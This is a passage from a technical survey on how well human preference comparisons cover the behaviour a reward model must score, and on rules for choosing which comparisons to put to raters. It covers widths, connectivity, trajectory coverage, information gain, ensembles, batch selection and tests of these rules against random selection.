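| a3: plain, no example | (0, 0, 0) | 0 |
| a4: plain, with an example | (0, 1, 0) | 0.1 |

Raters compare a1 with a2 100 times, and a2 with a3 once. The 100 comparisons all have the feature difference (0, 1, 0), and the single one has (1, 0, 0). Leaving out the third feature, which never varies, Σ has 1/101 and 100/101 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The width is therefore

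width(x) = √(101x₁² + 1.01x₂²).

| Pair | Feature difference | Comparisons | Width |
|---|---|---|---|
| a1 and a2 | (0, 1, 0) | 100 | 1.0 |
| a4 and a3 | (0, 1, 0) | 0 | 1.0 |
| a2 and a3 | (1, 0, 0) | 1 | 10.0 |
| a1 and a4 | (1, 0, 0) | 0 | 10.0 |
| a1 and a3 | (1, 1, 0) | 0 | 10.1 |
| a2 and a4 | (1, −1, 0) | 0 | 10.1 |

Raters never compared a4 with anything, but it differs from a3 exactly as a1 differs from a2, by a worked example, and they judged that difference 100 times. Answer a1 appears in 99% of the comparisons, yet its score relative to a3 depends on the value of jargon, which raters judged only once. Counting how often a behavior appears in the data can therefore be badly misleading, because coverage is a property of differences between behaviors.

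The rater has a 27% chance of preferring a2 to a3 in that one judgment. If that happens, the learned weight for jargon is positive, although its true value is −1. By Ford's condition the weight would be infinite, because a3 has never won, but Zhu and colleagues limit the size of the weights, which stops it at about 1.4. Both answers with jargon then outscore their plain counterparts, so a greedy policy, which always takes the highest-scoring answer, picks a1 or a2 and loses at least 1 point compared with a4.

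More comparisons of a1 with a2 would not help. Zhu and colleagues prove that the greedy policy's average loss stays above 0.1 however many the raters make, and with 100 comparisons it is about 0.3. In their simulations with 10 to 500 comparisons, the error on the compared pairs kept shrinking, but the greedy policy still performed poorly. A policy that chooses actions by a lower bound on each score avoids this problem. Another comparison of a2 with a3, a pair with a large width, would reduce the uncertainty directly.

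Even the well-covered pair can be ranked in the wrong order. The standard error for a4 against a3 is about 0.2, twice the true gap of 0.1, so a3 gets the higher score in more than a quarter of such datasets. That mistake loses only 0.1 points, compared with 1 point for the mistake about jargon.

Comparisons constrain only the differences between scores, so an uncertainty range for a single score is not worth computing. If two answers have the features (1, 1) and (1, 0), comparing them determines the second weight but not the first, because the first feature is the same in both. The difference between their scores is then well determined, but either score could be off by any amount. Zhu and colleagues therefore measure each answer's score relative to a reference point. As a rule of thumb, they suggest using the most common feature vector in the data.

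### Coverage for a particular use

A width describes one pair, but developers usually want to know whether a dataset will serve for a whole range of behavior. The connectivity measure of Pukdee and colleagues puts a number on this for a chosen distribution of test pairs. Take any two score functions f and g that the reward model could learn, and write Δf and Δg for the score differences they assign to a pair. Connectivity is the smallest value, over all choices of f and g, of

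average of (Δf − Δg)² on the compared pairs / average of (Δf − Δg)² on the test pairs.

It is 1 if the test pairs have the same distribution as the compared pairs.

When scores are weighted sums of features and the test is a single pair, connectivity is 1/width². In the four-answer example, it is 0.99 if the test pair is a4 against a3 and 0.01 if it is a1 against a3. If the test draws equally on all six pairs, connectivity is 0.015, because the poorly covered direction determines the value. When every behavior has its own score and the test pairs are uniform, connectivity is proportional to λ₂.

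Pukdee and colleagues prove that the mean squared error in test score differences is at most a quantity inversely proportional to connectivity. Whether such errors matter depends on the margin, the size of the true score difference. An error can reverse the predicted order of a pair only if it is at least as large as the margin. For any threshold k, this gives

accuracy ≥ share of test pairs with a margin of at least k − (mean squared error)/k².

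Suppose 90% of test pairs have a margin of at least 1. If the mean squared error is 0.04, at least 86% of the predicted orders are right. If connectivity is a quarter as high and the error rises proportionally, to 0.16, the guarantee drops to 74%.

They tested both parts of this account on an artificial problem with 16 items, where a small neural network defined the true scores. In one test, they kept the items in the same order but spaced their scores evenly, which made the smallest margin as large as possible. This raised accuracy substantially when there were few comparisons, but the advantage shrank as the dataset grew, because even small margins are enough once the errors are tiny.

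In another test, they varied which items appeared in the comparisons. Connectivity was 3.3 when the rejected items were drawn uniformly. It fell to 0.03 when nearly all the items came from the bottom of the scale and to 0.006 when nearly all came from the top, and accuracy was poor at both extremes. (Values can exceed 1 because this version of the measure divides by a variance and because compared pairs can differ more than test pairs do.) The estimates were stable in the middle of the range but varied by 44% to 96% at the extremes, so a very low value is useful mainly as a warning.

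Low connectivity coincided with failure here because the comparisons gave little information about most of the scale, so many wrong score functions fitted them about as well as the right one. High connectivity did not ensure success. Pukdee and colleagues attribute this asymmetry to the measure's worst-case nature: low connectivity means that some score functions are hard to learn, but the true one may not be among them. This explains why learning might still succeed with low connectivity, but margins better explain why it might fail with high connectivity.

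A further test by Pukdee and colleagues supports this. They multiplied the true scores by different factors, then chose the comparisons to maximize connectivity. Connectivity rose at every scale, but accuracy improved only where the margins were large.

Margins also help explain the UltraFeedback test results for scoring layers trained on four public datasets. SHP has the highest connectivity of the four but the smallest margin.

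| Training data | Margin | Connectivity (× 10⁻⁴) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.85 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |

With only four datasets, this is suggestive at most. The margins also come from the learned scores, whereas the theorem concerns the true ones. A score difference of 10 implies that a choice is nearly certain, but these models got 18% to 26% of the test pairs wrong.

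The connectivity figures also need careful interpretation. UltraFeedback's training pairs should have a connectivity near 1 to test pairs from the same source, but the measured value is 0.0009. The language model behind the scoring layer has 4,096 features, and connectivity depends on the worst direction in that feature space. The low value may therefore reflect a few directions along which 10,000 pairs happened to vary very little and that hardly affect accuracy.

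### Whole trajectories

Checking coverage one step at a time can fail when raters compare whole trajectories. *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Zhan, Uehara and colleagues, 2023) compares two ways of checking whether a dataset covers a target policy. Per-step coverage measures how much more often the target policy takes an action in a given state and step than the data does. Per-trajectory coverage makes the same comparison for entire trajectories. If the target's action appears in the data half the time at each of ten steps, independently, the per-step ratio is 2 and the per-trajectory ratio is 2¹⁰, or 1,024.

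Zhan and colleagues prove that good per-step coverage is not enough to guarantee finding a good policy, even if the true reward is a sum of per-step rewards. For any per-step ratio above 1, there are cases in which no algorithm can reliably find a good policy, however many comparisons it has. But if the per-trajectory ratio is bounded, the achievable loss shrinks as comparisons accumulate.

Suppose a policy writes emails in two steps, choosing a formal or casual opening and then a formal or casual closing. Raters only compare emails that have a formal opening and casual closing with emails that have the reverse. Each choice appears in half the data, so the per-step ratio is 2. If the raters split evenly, formality may be worth 1 point in both places or −1 point in both places. The best email is formal throughout in the first case and casual throughout in the second, and no number of these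 comparisons can distinguish the two cases. Rating the openings and closings separately would distinguish them.

The email data fails because the two choices always vary in opposite directions. Every comparison has the feature difference (1, −1) or its reverse, so the direction (1, 1) has infinite width. Data that varies the steps independently constrains score differences much better. In the ten-step case, if each step's reward has its own weight, the target trajectory has a width of only 2.2 relative to the average trajectory in the data, even though only one in 1,024 trajectories is the target.

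Zhan and colleagues define a coverage measure that accounts for the class of possible rewards in this way. It is at most the width when rewards are weighted sums of features, and at most the square root of the per-trajectory ratio, here 32, when the reward could be any function of the trajectory. The number of comparisons needed grows with the square of this measure, so assuming that each step is rewarded separately can save a great deal of labeling, but the saving isn't real if raters care about how the steps fit together.

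### When the features are learned too

Widths depend on the features. Most developers train the whole network, so the comparisons change the features as well as the weights. In the four-answer example, suppose the network also learns a feature for answers that combine jargon with a worked example. The 100 comparisons now measure what an example is worth in an answer full of jargon, which may differ from its worth in a plain answer. So the width of a4 against a3 goes from 1.0 to infinity, even though the data are the same.

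Fixed features can also be wrong in a way that the computed uncertainty doesn't reflect. In the example of the 900-word answer, suppose raters made 10,000 comparisons between answers of up to 300 words whose lengths differ by 100 words. With a single length feature, the standard error of the long answer's 6-point lead would be only about 0.14. That figure is correct if value keeps rising linearly with length, but the comparisons don't test this assumption beyond 300 words.

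Zhu and colleagues extend their bound to scores that are not weighted sums of features. The extended bound replaces the features with gradients, which measure how much a score changes with a small change to each of the network's parameters. But it also has an extra term that depends on how curved the score function is and does not shrink with more comparisons. Zhu and colleagues leave open whether a better analysis could remove the extra term, and how to construct valid bounds for features that change slowly during training.

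A large width or low connectivity computed from fixed features is still a useful warning for a network that can adjust its features. The network can also keep those features unchanged, so it can learn every score function they allow, and many others. Pukdee and colleagues point out that enlarging the set of possible score functions can lower connectivity but not raise it. They suggest computing connectivity for a simple linear model first, since a dataset that covers the intended use poorly for that model will cover it no better for the full network. Good coverage for the linear model doesn't guarantee good coverage for the full network.

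## Choosing the next comparison to put to a rater

In the four-answer example, more comparisons of a2 with a3 would help, but more comparisons of a1 with a2 would not. Developers can search for helpful pairs with a query selection rule, a formula that ranks candidate comparisons by how useful a rater's judgment would be.

With most rules, the developer keeps a set of score functions that fit the answers so far and computes what each predicts for every candidate pair. A rater judges the pair the rule ranks highest, the developer updates the set, and the process repeats. Finding the best sequence of queries is computationally intractable, so the standard rules optimize only the next query, as Bıyık, Talati and Sadigh (2021) explain in *APReL*, their paper on a software library of such rules.

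### Volume removal

*Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues, 2017) proposed volume removal for systems such as self-driving cars. The method scores each trajectory by a weighted sum of known features and starts from a probability distribution over the possible weights. After each answer, it multiplies every weight vector's probability by the probability that vector had assigned to the answer. Vectors that predicted the answer poorly lose most of their probability, and the total probability lost across all vectors is the volume removed.

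Let p̄ be the chance that the rater picks the first behavior, averaged over the plausible weight vectors. Picking the first removes a volume of 1 − p̄, and picking the second removes p̄. The rule guards against the less helpful answer, as Bıyık and Sadigh (2018) set out in *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*:

choose the pair that maximizes min(p̄, 1 − p̄).

The developer needs hand-designed features and a model of how the robot moves. Sadigh and colleagues created the trajectories from scratch for each query. This requires a new round of sampling each time (Bıyık and Sadigh drew 1,000 weight vectors) and a numerical optimization over both trajectories. Bıyık, Anari and Sadigh (2024) report in *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences* that participants in one user study raised concerns about the speed.

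The rule's value peaks at p̄ = 50%, even for some queries whose answers teach nothing. *Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2019) proves that a query comparing two identical trajectories, for example, always reaches this maximum. The paper argues that volume removal has worked in practice only because the optimizer tends to settle on some other local maximum first.

### Information gain

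Bıyık, Palan and colleagues propose ranking pairs by information gain instead:

information gain = H(p̄) − average of H(p), where H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

H is the entropy of a choice, which measures in bits how unpredictable the choice is. The first term is the developer's uncertainty about the rater's answer. The second is the uncertainty that would remain even if the developer knew the true score function, because raters are noisy. The difference between them is how much the developer can expect to learn about the score function from the answer.

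If every plausible score function predicts 50% for a pair, both terms are 1 bit and the gain is zero. If half of the functions instead predict 90% and half predict 10%, the average is still 50% and the first term is still 1 bit, but each function's prediction is less uncertain, with an entropy of 0.47 bits. The gain is then 0.53 bits. Volume removal gives both pairs its maximum value of 0.5.

Bıyık, Palan and colleagues illustrate the difference with a household robot learning how fast to reach for a plate. The user may prefer any speed from 0 to 10 meters per second. Asking whether 4.9 or 5.1 is better splits the range in half, but no user could tell the two speeds apart. Asking whether 2 or 8 is better splits the range at the same point. If scores fall with the squared distance from the preferred speed, the first question yields about 0.19 bits of information and the second about 0.96.

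Information gain needs the same samples as volume removal and computation of the same order. Bıyık, Palan and colleagues prove that, with a finite set of candidates and ignoring sampling error, choosing each query by looking only one answer ahead gains 95% as much information as the best possible sequence if it uses about three times as many queries.

A developer can also use the rule to decide when to stop asking questions. If the developer sets a threshold in bits for a question to be worth the rater's time, the robot should stop once no pair's gain exceeds it. With a threshold of 0.2 bits, the robot would ask about 2 and 8 but not about 4.9 and 5.1. The threshold is hard to set because a rater's time has no natural value in bits.

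### Ensemble disagreement

Neural reward models make it difficult to sample plausible score functions, so Christiano and colleagues used an ensemble, several reward models trained on the same task, and chose the pairs on which the models' predictions varied most. Shin, Dragan and Brown (2023), in *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning*, count votes. If a fraction v of the models favors the first behavior, then

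disagreement = v(1 − v).

Scoring a candidate requires only one pass through each model. The main cost is training several models instead of one. But votes discard how confident each model is, as a comparison of the three rules on four pairs shows:

| Chance of the first behavior winning, by model | Volume removed | Information gain (bits) | Vote disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 50% | 0.50 | 0 | Depends on how ties break |
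| Half 90%, half 10% | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.25 |
| Half 55%, half 45% | 0.50 | 0.007 | 0.25 |
| Half 99%, half 60% | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0 |

The third pair gets the highest possible disagreement, although its answer is worth almost nothing. The fourth gets zero, even though its answer would help determine the size of the score difference. Small ensembles also produce many ties in a large pool, because with five models v(1 − v) can only be 0, 0.16 or 0.24.

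### The widest feature difference

A developer with fixed features can choose the pair whose feature difference x has the largest width, because the comparisons so far determine its score difference least accurately. Statisticians call this kind of planning optimal design. A common version, which Stanford's *Machine Learning from Human Preferences* course teaches, also accounts for how noisy the answer will be:

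choose the pair that maximizes log(1 + p(1 − p) x′Cx).

C is the covariance of the current uncertainty about the weights, so √(x′Cx) is the standard error of the pair's score difference. The factor p(1 − p) gives lower priority to pairs on which raters would mostly agree.

In the four-answer data, the width rule selects either a1 against a3 or a2 against a4, which tie for the largest width. The answers in each pair differ in jargon and in whether they include a worked example.

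The determinant of the matrix that adds up xx′ over all comparisons measures the total information about the two weights. It starts at 100. Comparing a1 with a3 raises it to 201, comparing a2 with a3 raises it to 200, and comparing a1 with a2 raises it only to 101. Nearly all the benefit comes from asking about jargon, and asking about the worked example adds very little. Including p(1 − p), computed from the true scores, breaks the near-tie in favor of comparing a1 with a3, because the scores of a1 and a3 are closer than those of a2 and a3.

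If raters compare a1 with a3, the widest remaining pair is a2 against a4 whichever answer they give, so a developer can plan many queries in advance. *Active Preference Optimization for Sample Efficient RLHF* (2024) uses this in a practical version for language models, which computes the feature differences once, stores them, and ranks pairs with the inverse covariance of those differences. It leaves out the p(1 − p) weights because they take more computation to update.

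The rule fails when the features are poor. It favors the direction that has varied least in the data, even if raters don't care about it. It also cannot detect when a weighted sum is the wrong kind of score function. *Simultaneous Forward and Inverse Human-in-the-Loop Optimization* (2026) used a different active rule in simulations of a human and a robot. There, a linear reward model stopped improving with more than 10% of preferences still wrong, while a more flexible model kept improving.

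### Thompson sampling

Thompson sampling, a method from 1933, draws one plausible score function at random and acts as if it were true. To build a comparison, a developer can draw two functions and pair the behavior that scores highest under the first with the one that scores highest under the second. Raters therefore see behaviors that are probably good much more often than ones that are probably bad.

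Drawing each response with a probability equal to its chance of being the best suits a system that learns while serving users, because most of the responses users see are good. It is less suited to learning accurate scores, because it often draws the same response twice, leaving the rater nothing to compare. If A has an 80% chance of being the best response and B has a 20% chance, two independent draws pair A with B only 32% of the time. At 99% and 1%, the draws produce different responses only about 2% of the time.

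*Sample-Efficient Alignment for LLMs* (2024) offers a variant for paid raters. Thompson sampling picks the first response, and the second is the response whose comparison with the first has the most uncertain outcome across plausible reward functions. The main obstacle, according to the paper, is that drawing reward functions in proportion to their probability is intractable for nearly all reward models the size of a language model.

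### Subspace filtering for neural reward models

Zhou and Bıyık (2026), in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, make this sampling cheap for smaller networks. Their reward models have two hidden layers of 64 units, and so more than 4,000 weights. Tracking how uncertainty about every weight relates to uncertainty about every other would take a matrix of more than 16 million entries. Their method, PreferenceEKF, tracks uncertainty in only 200 directions, which takes 40,000. It works as follows:

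1. Train the network on a small initial set of comparisons and record its weights at each training step.
2. Find the 200 directions in which the weights moved most, using a singular value decomposition. The network's weights are then θ = Az + θ*, where θ* is the end point of training, A holds the directions and z is a list of 200 numbers.
3. Represent what is known about z by a Gaussian distribution, with a mean and a covariance.
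4. Draw 100 values of z, turn each into a full network, and select the pair with the highest information gain.
5. Update the distribution with an extended Kalman filter, a standard tool for tracking moving objects. The mean shifts according to how far the answer was from the prediction, and the covariance shrinks in the directions that the pair gave information about.
6. Return to step 4.

The filter uses each answer once, while the alternatives retrain on all the answers so far. Zhou and Bıyık tested it on 12 simulated control tasks with 60 queries each and computer-generated choices. The filter ran about 5 times as fast as an ensemble of five models and predicted held-out choices at least as well as the four alternatives. Its advantage remained when every method used only five sampled models, so it did not come just from drawing more of them.

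Policies trained on the reward models from all the active methods performed about equally well, so better predictions did not lead to better policies. None of the methods predicted choices well when the answers came from a crowd of human annotators, which Zhou and Bıyık attribute to differences in the annotators' preferences. They also say it is unclear whether the approach will work for reward models built on large language models. The method also risks missing errors outside its 200 directions, because it assumes no uncertainty there and so will not select comparisons to reveal them.

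Of the three rules, only information gain did at least as well as random selection with all five ways of representing uncertainty. Shin and colleagues had found the opposite ranking, with ensemble disagreement performing best. One possible reason is that information gain relies on the models' predicted probabilities, which may be inaccurate, while disagreement depends only on which behavior each model ranks higher. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) examines whether any of these rules reliably beats random selection for recent language models.

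### Accurate scores or a good policy

Apart from Thompson sampling, these rules reduce uncertainty about the scores wherever it is large. *Information Directed Reward Learning for Reinforcement Learning* (Lindner, Turchetta and colleagues, 2021) argues that much of this effort is wasted if the goal is a good policy. In its example, a robot collects food for a person whose tastes it doesn't know, and it has time for only four moves. Two routes could be best. Both collect the cherry and neither reaches the pear, so the person's opinion of cherries and pears cannot affect the choice. The routes differ only in whether they collect the apple or the corn, so the robot needs ratings for just those two foods instead of all four.

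Information directed reward learning (IDRL) applies this idea in two steps. G(π) is the return of policy π, which is uncertain because the reward is uncertain.

1. From a set of candidate policies, choose the two, π₁ and π₂, with the greatest uncertainty about G(π₁) − G(π₂).
2. Choose the query whose answer gives the most information about that difference.

If beliefs about the four foods are independent and each has a variance of 1, the difference between the routes has a variance of 2. An exact rating of the apple lowers that variance to 1, while a rating of the cherry leaves it at 2. The developer generates the candidate policies by Thompson sampling, repeatedly drawing a plausible reward function and training a policy for it.

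Lindner and colleagues tested the method on two simulated robots that had to move along a corridor and stop at a goal. A simulated expert rated 20 short clips. The shortfall is the return lost compared with a policy trained on the true reward.

| How queries were chosen | Shortfall, swimming robot | Shortfall, four-legged robot |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 11.8 | 15 |
| Information gain about the reward | 13.3 | 17.2 |
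| IDRL, candidates updated 20 times | 2.4 | 2.2 |
| IDRL, candidates updated once | 7.6 | 12 |

Choosing queries by information gain about the whole reward did no better here than choosing them at random, because it spread the queries evenly over the corridor. IDRL first made queries near the robot's starting position and moved on as the policy improved. It did not always learn a more accurate reward function overall, even when its policies were much better.

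Each IDRL run took about 40 hours with frequent updates and 10 to 20 hours with a single update, compared with 2 to 3 hours for the other methods. In a larger test with neural networks and 1,400 comparisons, IDRL learned faster on average over eight standard control tasks, but it did worse than random selection on some of them, including one with a simulated running cheetah.

A reward model trained this way is also less reusable. If someone later opens a path to the pear, the model will not have learned the pear's reward. Lindner and colleagues acknowledge that IDRL might not be the best choice for a reward model that has to generalize, and suggest choosing queries for a range of environments. The same caution applies when developers intend to use a chatbot's reward model with several policies, because the policies that could plausibly be best then differ in more ways, so more of the scores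 matter.

### Where the candidate pairs come from

A selection rule can only choose from the pairs it is given. Recorded behavior is the safest source of pairs, because comparing it requires no new actions in the world. Shin and colleagues took recordings of a simulated robot moving between random points in a maze and asked for comparisons of short segments. The robot learned to circle the maze counterclockwise, although no recording contained a full circuit. This worked because the recordings contained all the pieces of the circuit. If a kind of movement had been missing from the recordings, no rule could have selected a comparison that included it.

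Samples from the current policy are closer to the behavior that the reward model will have to score next, but the policy may almost never produce the behavior that most needs a low score. For language models, developers can also use responses from other models. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) takes responses from a pool of language models and compares seven ways of picking pairs, including random choice and a rule called InfoMax.

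Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, therefore synthesize behavior to ask about, including dangerous behavior that no robot has carried out. Their method, ReQueST, first trains a generative model on recorded trajectories, so that it can judge how realistic a new one is. It then searches for the trajectory τ that maximizes

J(τ) + λ log P(τ),

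where J measures how useful a label would be, P(τ) is the trajectory's probability under the generative model, and λ sets how much realism counts. The user labels each step as good, neutral or unsafe, and the developer retrains an ensemble of reward models. ReQueST uses four versions of J in turn:

| Objective | What J measures | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty | Average divergence of each model's prediction from the ensemble's mean | Get labels likely to change the model |
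| High reward | Sum of predicted rewards | Find behavior that scores well but shouldn't |
| Low reward | Minus that sum | Add unsafe behavior to the data |
| Novelty | Average distance from trajectories already labeled | Spread the labels out |

For a single step, the uncertainty objective is identical to information gain. The high-reward objective targets faulty extrapolation more directly. In one task, an agent had to reach a goal area while avoiding a trap. The first demonstrations ran from the lower left toward the goal, and the reward model extrapolated that going further up and to the right was even better. The first high-reward queries were in the upper right corner, and the error disappeared after the simulated user labeled them neutral.

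The agent trained in one corner and then started from the opposite one, next to the trap. With ReQueST, the reward model classified every unsafe state correctly and the agent never entered the trap. Two baselines used labels only for behavior from the training environment. Their reward models never learned about the trap, and their agents failed 75% of the time.

Reddy and colleagues designed this test to favor synthetic queries. When the agent started in the same place in training and testing, ReQueST did no better than the baselines, and sometimes worse. The users were simulated, and they labeled single steps instead of comparing pairs, although Reddy and colleagues note that comparisons could work too. The method is said to learn about danger without visiting it, but its generative model needs data, and the random exploration used to collect that data can enter unsafe states. In the trap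 task, they avoided this by programming the dynamics by hand.

No single objective was best in every task. Leaving out uncertainty hurt performance in the trap task and in recognizing handwritten digits. In a car-racing game, leaving out low-reward queries hurt most, because the car rarely left the road without them. Novelty helped early in the digit task but later wasted queries on images that looked much like ones the user had already labeled.

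### Choosing several queries at once

Asking one question at a time keeps raters waiting and prevents them from working in parallel, so developers usually select a batch. Taking the top-ranked pairs works badly because they tend to be near copies. Suppose that for the best pair, half of the score functions predict a 90% chance that the rater prefers the first option and half predict 10%. The first answer provides 0.53 bits of information, but asking the same question again adds only 0.21. An equally uncertain question about something unrelated would add another 0.53.

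Finding the best batch exactly is out of reach. Bıyık, Anari and Sadigh calculate that choosing 10 queries from 200 would mean evaluating about 2 × 10¹⁶ combinations. They describe several shortcuts, which start from the 200 pairs with the highest information gain:

- **Medoids.** Group the feature differences into 10 clusters and take the most central query from each. A variant uses only queries on the outer boundary of the set, which are further apart.
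- **Successive elimination.** Find the two most similar queries, drop the less informative one, and repeat until 10 are left.
- **Determinantal point process.** Give every possible batch a value that rises with the information gain of its queries and falls with their similarity, then build up a high-value batch one query at a time.

In its simplest form, the last method values a batch of two queries at

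q₁² q₂² (1 − S²),

where q₁ and q₂ are their information gains and S is their similarity, from 0 for unrelated feature differences to 1 for identical ones. Two near copies with a gain of 0.5 each and a similarity of 0.95 have a value of 0.006. Replacing one of them with a less informative query, with a gain of 0.3 and a similarity of 0.1, raises the value to 0.022. Bıyık, Anari and Sadigh report that this method learned best in their experiments. Its similarity measure has a gap, though. Swapping the two behaviors in a query reverses its feature difference, so the formula treats the same question asked in reverse order as a very different one. Developers need to fix the order or compare the differences without regard to sign.

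Larger batches save time but need more queries in total, because the later comparisons in a batch are chosen without the earlier answers. This affects the width rule least, since the answers barely change which comparisons it picks. The right batch size also depends on how long retraining takes. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026), which trains only a scoring layer on top of a fixed language model, uses batches of 50.

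### Pairs that raters cannot judge

An informative pair is useless if the rater can't make sense of it. In the car-racing game, Reddy and colleagues found that optimizing trajectories freely made them incomprehensible, even when λ, the weight on realism, was high, so they had to start each query from a real state and restrict how the scene could change. Fully realistic queries worked best there. In the trap task, where a query was just a position on a map, they set λ to zero.

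Information gain accounts for some of this difficulty. Users in Bıyık, Palan and colleagues' study, which included a real robot arm, reported that its questions were easier than those from volume removal. The study also let users answer "About Equal" so that they were not forced to choose at random. But the formula accounts only for difficulty that comes from similar scores. If two long legal arguments differ greatly in quality, the Bradley–Terry formula may predict a near-certain choice even though a rater without legal training would be guessing. Reddy and colleagues raise the same concern about managing public transit or planning a course of drug treatments.

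The information gained from a query also depends on who answers it, and the most consistent annotators are most useful on close calls. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* (2026) describes a model in which each annotator has a consistency parameter β that multiplies the score difference. The information in an answer is then proportional to β²p(1 − p). On a close call, an annotator with a β of 2 provides four times as much information as one with a β of 1. If the scores differ by 3, the more consistent annotator provides only about a fifth as much, because that annotator's choice is almost certain in advance.

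When the rater is a language model, selection can also amplify its biases. *Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges* (2026) shows that errors which cancel over an ordinary mix of comparisons may stop canceling once a rule changes the mix. Suppose a judge overvalues length by one point on technical prompts and undervalues it by one point on casual ones. With equal numbers of each, the learned value of length is about right. If a rule rates technical prompts as more informative and draws 80% of its queries from them, the learned value is roughly 0.6 points too high. More queries in the same proportions would make the developer more confident in that value without correcting it.

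## Checking whether selected queries beat random ones

Picking comparisons at random takes almost no computation and needs no estimate of uncertainty. It also spreads the labels over whatever the pool contains, which makes it a stronger baseline than it may seem. Researchers who have tested query selection rules on language models disagree about whether the rules beat random selection.

### What a fair test needs

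A fair test gives both methods the same labeling budget and counts every judgment toward it. *ActiveUltraFeedback* includes a rule that pairs the best of 30 responses with the worst. A judge has to score all 30 to find that pair, but only two for a random pair. A graph of quality against the number of training pairs would not show this fifteenfold difference.

Both methods should also draw on the same candidates and get the same amount of tuning. For each rule that used uncertainty estimates, *ActiveUltraFeedback* searched a grid of 12 settings and kept the one with the best benchmark results. Random choice has no such settings. Even if the settings make no difference, chance variation would put the best of 12 runs about 1.6 standard deviations above the average run.

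Chance differences between runs can be as large as the gains from selecting queries. One rule in that project scored 0.034 higher than random choice on a reward-model benchmark, but its scores had a standard deviation of 0.025 between runs. A developer would need about nine runs of each method to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 0.034.

The test also needs a task where the reward affects how well the trained policy performs. Shin and colleagues replaced the true reward with a constant in a set of standard control benchmarks. On one set of recordings of a simulated hopping robot, the policy trained on the constant scored 1,193 and the policy trained on the true reward scored 1,152, so those recordings can't be used to show that one way of choosing queries is better than another.

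Accuracy on further pairs from the same pool is easy to measure, but the reward model will have to score whatever the trained policy produces, so the test should include that behavior. Selection also has a cost of its own. It pays when

labels saved × price per label > extra cost of generating and scoring candidates.

### A rare prompt that random choice misses

*Active Preference Optimization for Sample Efficient RLHF* proves that choosing prompts at random can leave a large error that more labels don't reduce, as long as there are far fewer labels than prompts. The proof uses N prompts, each with a better and a worse response. The feature difference between the two responses is (1, 0) for every prompt except one, where it is (−1/2, √3/2). The true weights are α(1/2, √3/2), so the better response has a reward α/2 higher on every prompt.

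With N = 10,000 prompts and 500 labels, the proof sets α to 2 log(N − 1), so the better response leads by 9.2 points and raters almost never choose the worse one. There is a 90% chance that they never see the rare prompt and always choose the better response. In that case, the best fit among weight vectors no longer than the true one is (α, 0), which puts all the weight on the first feature. On the rare prompt, this reward model scores the better response 9.2 points below the worse one.

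A rule that picks the widest feature difference would cover both kinds of prompt within two queries, because an answer about one leaves the other direction uncertain. If the raters answer both correctly, the best fit equals the true weights.

The result depends on how the loss is measured. The theorem is about the loss on the worst prompt, but the average loss over all 10,000 prompts is only 0.0009 points. The error also lasts only while labels are scarce, because after 30,000 random queries there is a 95% chance that raters have seen the rare prompt. Finally, the theorem assumes that scores are weighted sums of known features.

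The paper also proves that with active selection, the worst-prompt loss shrinks at least as fast as √(κ/T), up to other factors, where T is the number of labels and κ is 1 divided by the slope of the sigmoid at the largest score difference the model allows. In this example κ is about 100 million, so the guarantee becomes useful only with far more labels than there are prompts. The theory shows that random choice can fail badly on a rare prompt, but not how often selection will help.

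Selected queries beat random ones in the paper's experiments. On film reviews, a reward model trained on 250 selected pairs predicted held-out preferences better than one trained on 2,000 random pairs. In a dialogue test, the policy trained with selected pairs won 60% of matchups against the one trained with random pairs. But for that test, the researchers built a training pool with more near-ties than the source data (56% of pairs, compared with 43%) to make careful selection matter.

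### Early results in simulated control

Shin and colleagues found that choosing queries by ensemble disagreement beat choosing them at random on four of the five tasks where the reward mattered, by 15 to 25 points, but lost by 21 points on the fifth, a traffic-merging task. They averaged scores over three runs and scaled them so that a policy trained on the true reward scored 100. The quality of the uncertainty estimate mattered as much as the selection rule. When they estimated uncertainty with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a single network, the same rule beat random choice on only one of the five tasks.

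For language models, Adam Gleave and Geoffrey Irving reported in 2022 that selection with an ensemble did no better than random choice.

### Fresh responses from one policy

*Random Is Hard to Beat* tests query selection in online preference training. At each step, the policy writes new responses, a judge compares them, and direct preference optimization updates the policy. The selection rule first picks the prompts on which the policy's responses are least predictable. It then picks the response pairs with the largest gap between the scores implied by the policy's own probabilities.

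The researchers trained four models with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters, using judges that ranged from a small, weak reward model called DeBERTa to GPT-5. Both methods had the same labeling budget and three seeds. The win rate is how often the judge prefers the trained policy to its starting point. Capability is the change in average accuracy on seven standard benchmarks, in percentage points. Four of the results show how much the outcome varied:

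| Model, data and judge | Win rate, random | Win rate, selected | Capability, random | Capability, selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B, harmlessness, Beaver (a safety reward model) | 0.55 ± 0.20 | 0.76 ± 0.20 | −9.55 ± 15.90 | +0.06 ± 0.36 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, harmlessness, GPT-5-mini | 0.85 ± 0.01 | 0.66 ± 0.01 | +0.48 ± 0.30 | +0.71 ± 0.17 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, UltraFeedback, DeBERTa | 0.81 ± 0.02 | 0.44 ± 0.34 | +1.11 ± 0.57 | −9.42 ± 18.90 |
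| Qwen2.5-7B, UltraFeedback, GPT-5 | 0.55 ± 0.00 | 0.49 ± 0.01 | +0.09 ± 0.10 | +0.05 ± 0.03 |

Selected pairs had a higher average win rate than random pairs in 10 of the 27 combinations of model, data and judge, and a lower one in the other 17. Many of these differences were smaller than the spread between seeds. Selected pairs preserved capability better than random pairs in 16 of the 27 combinations.

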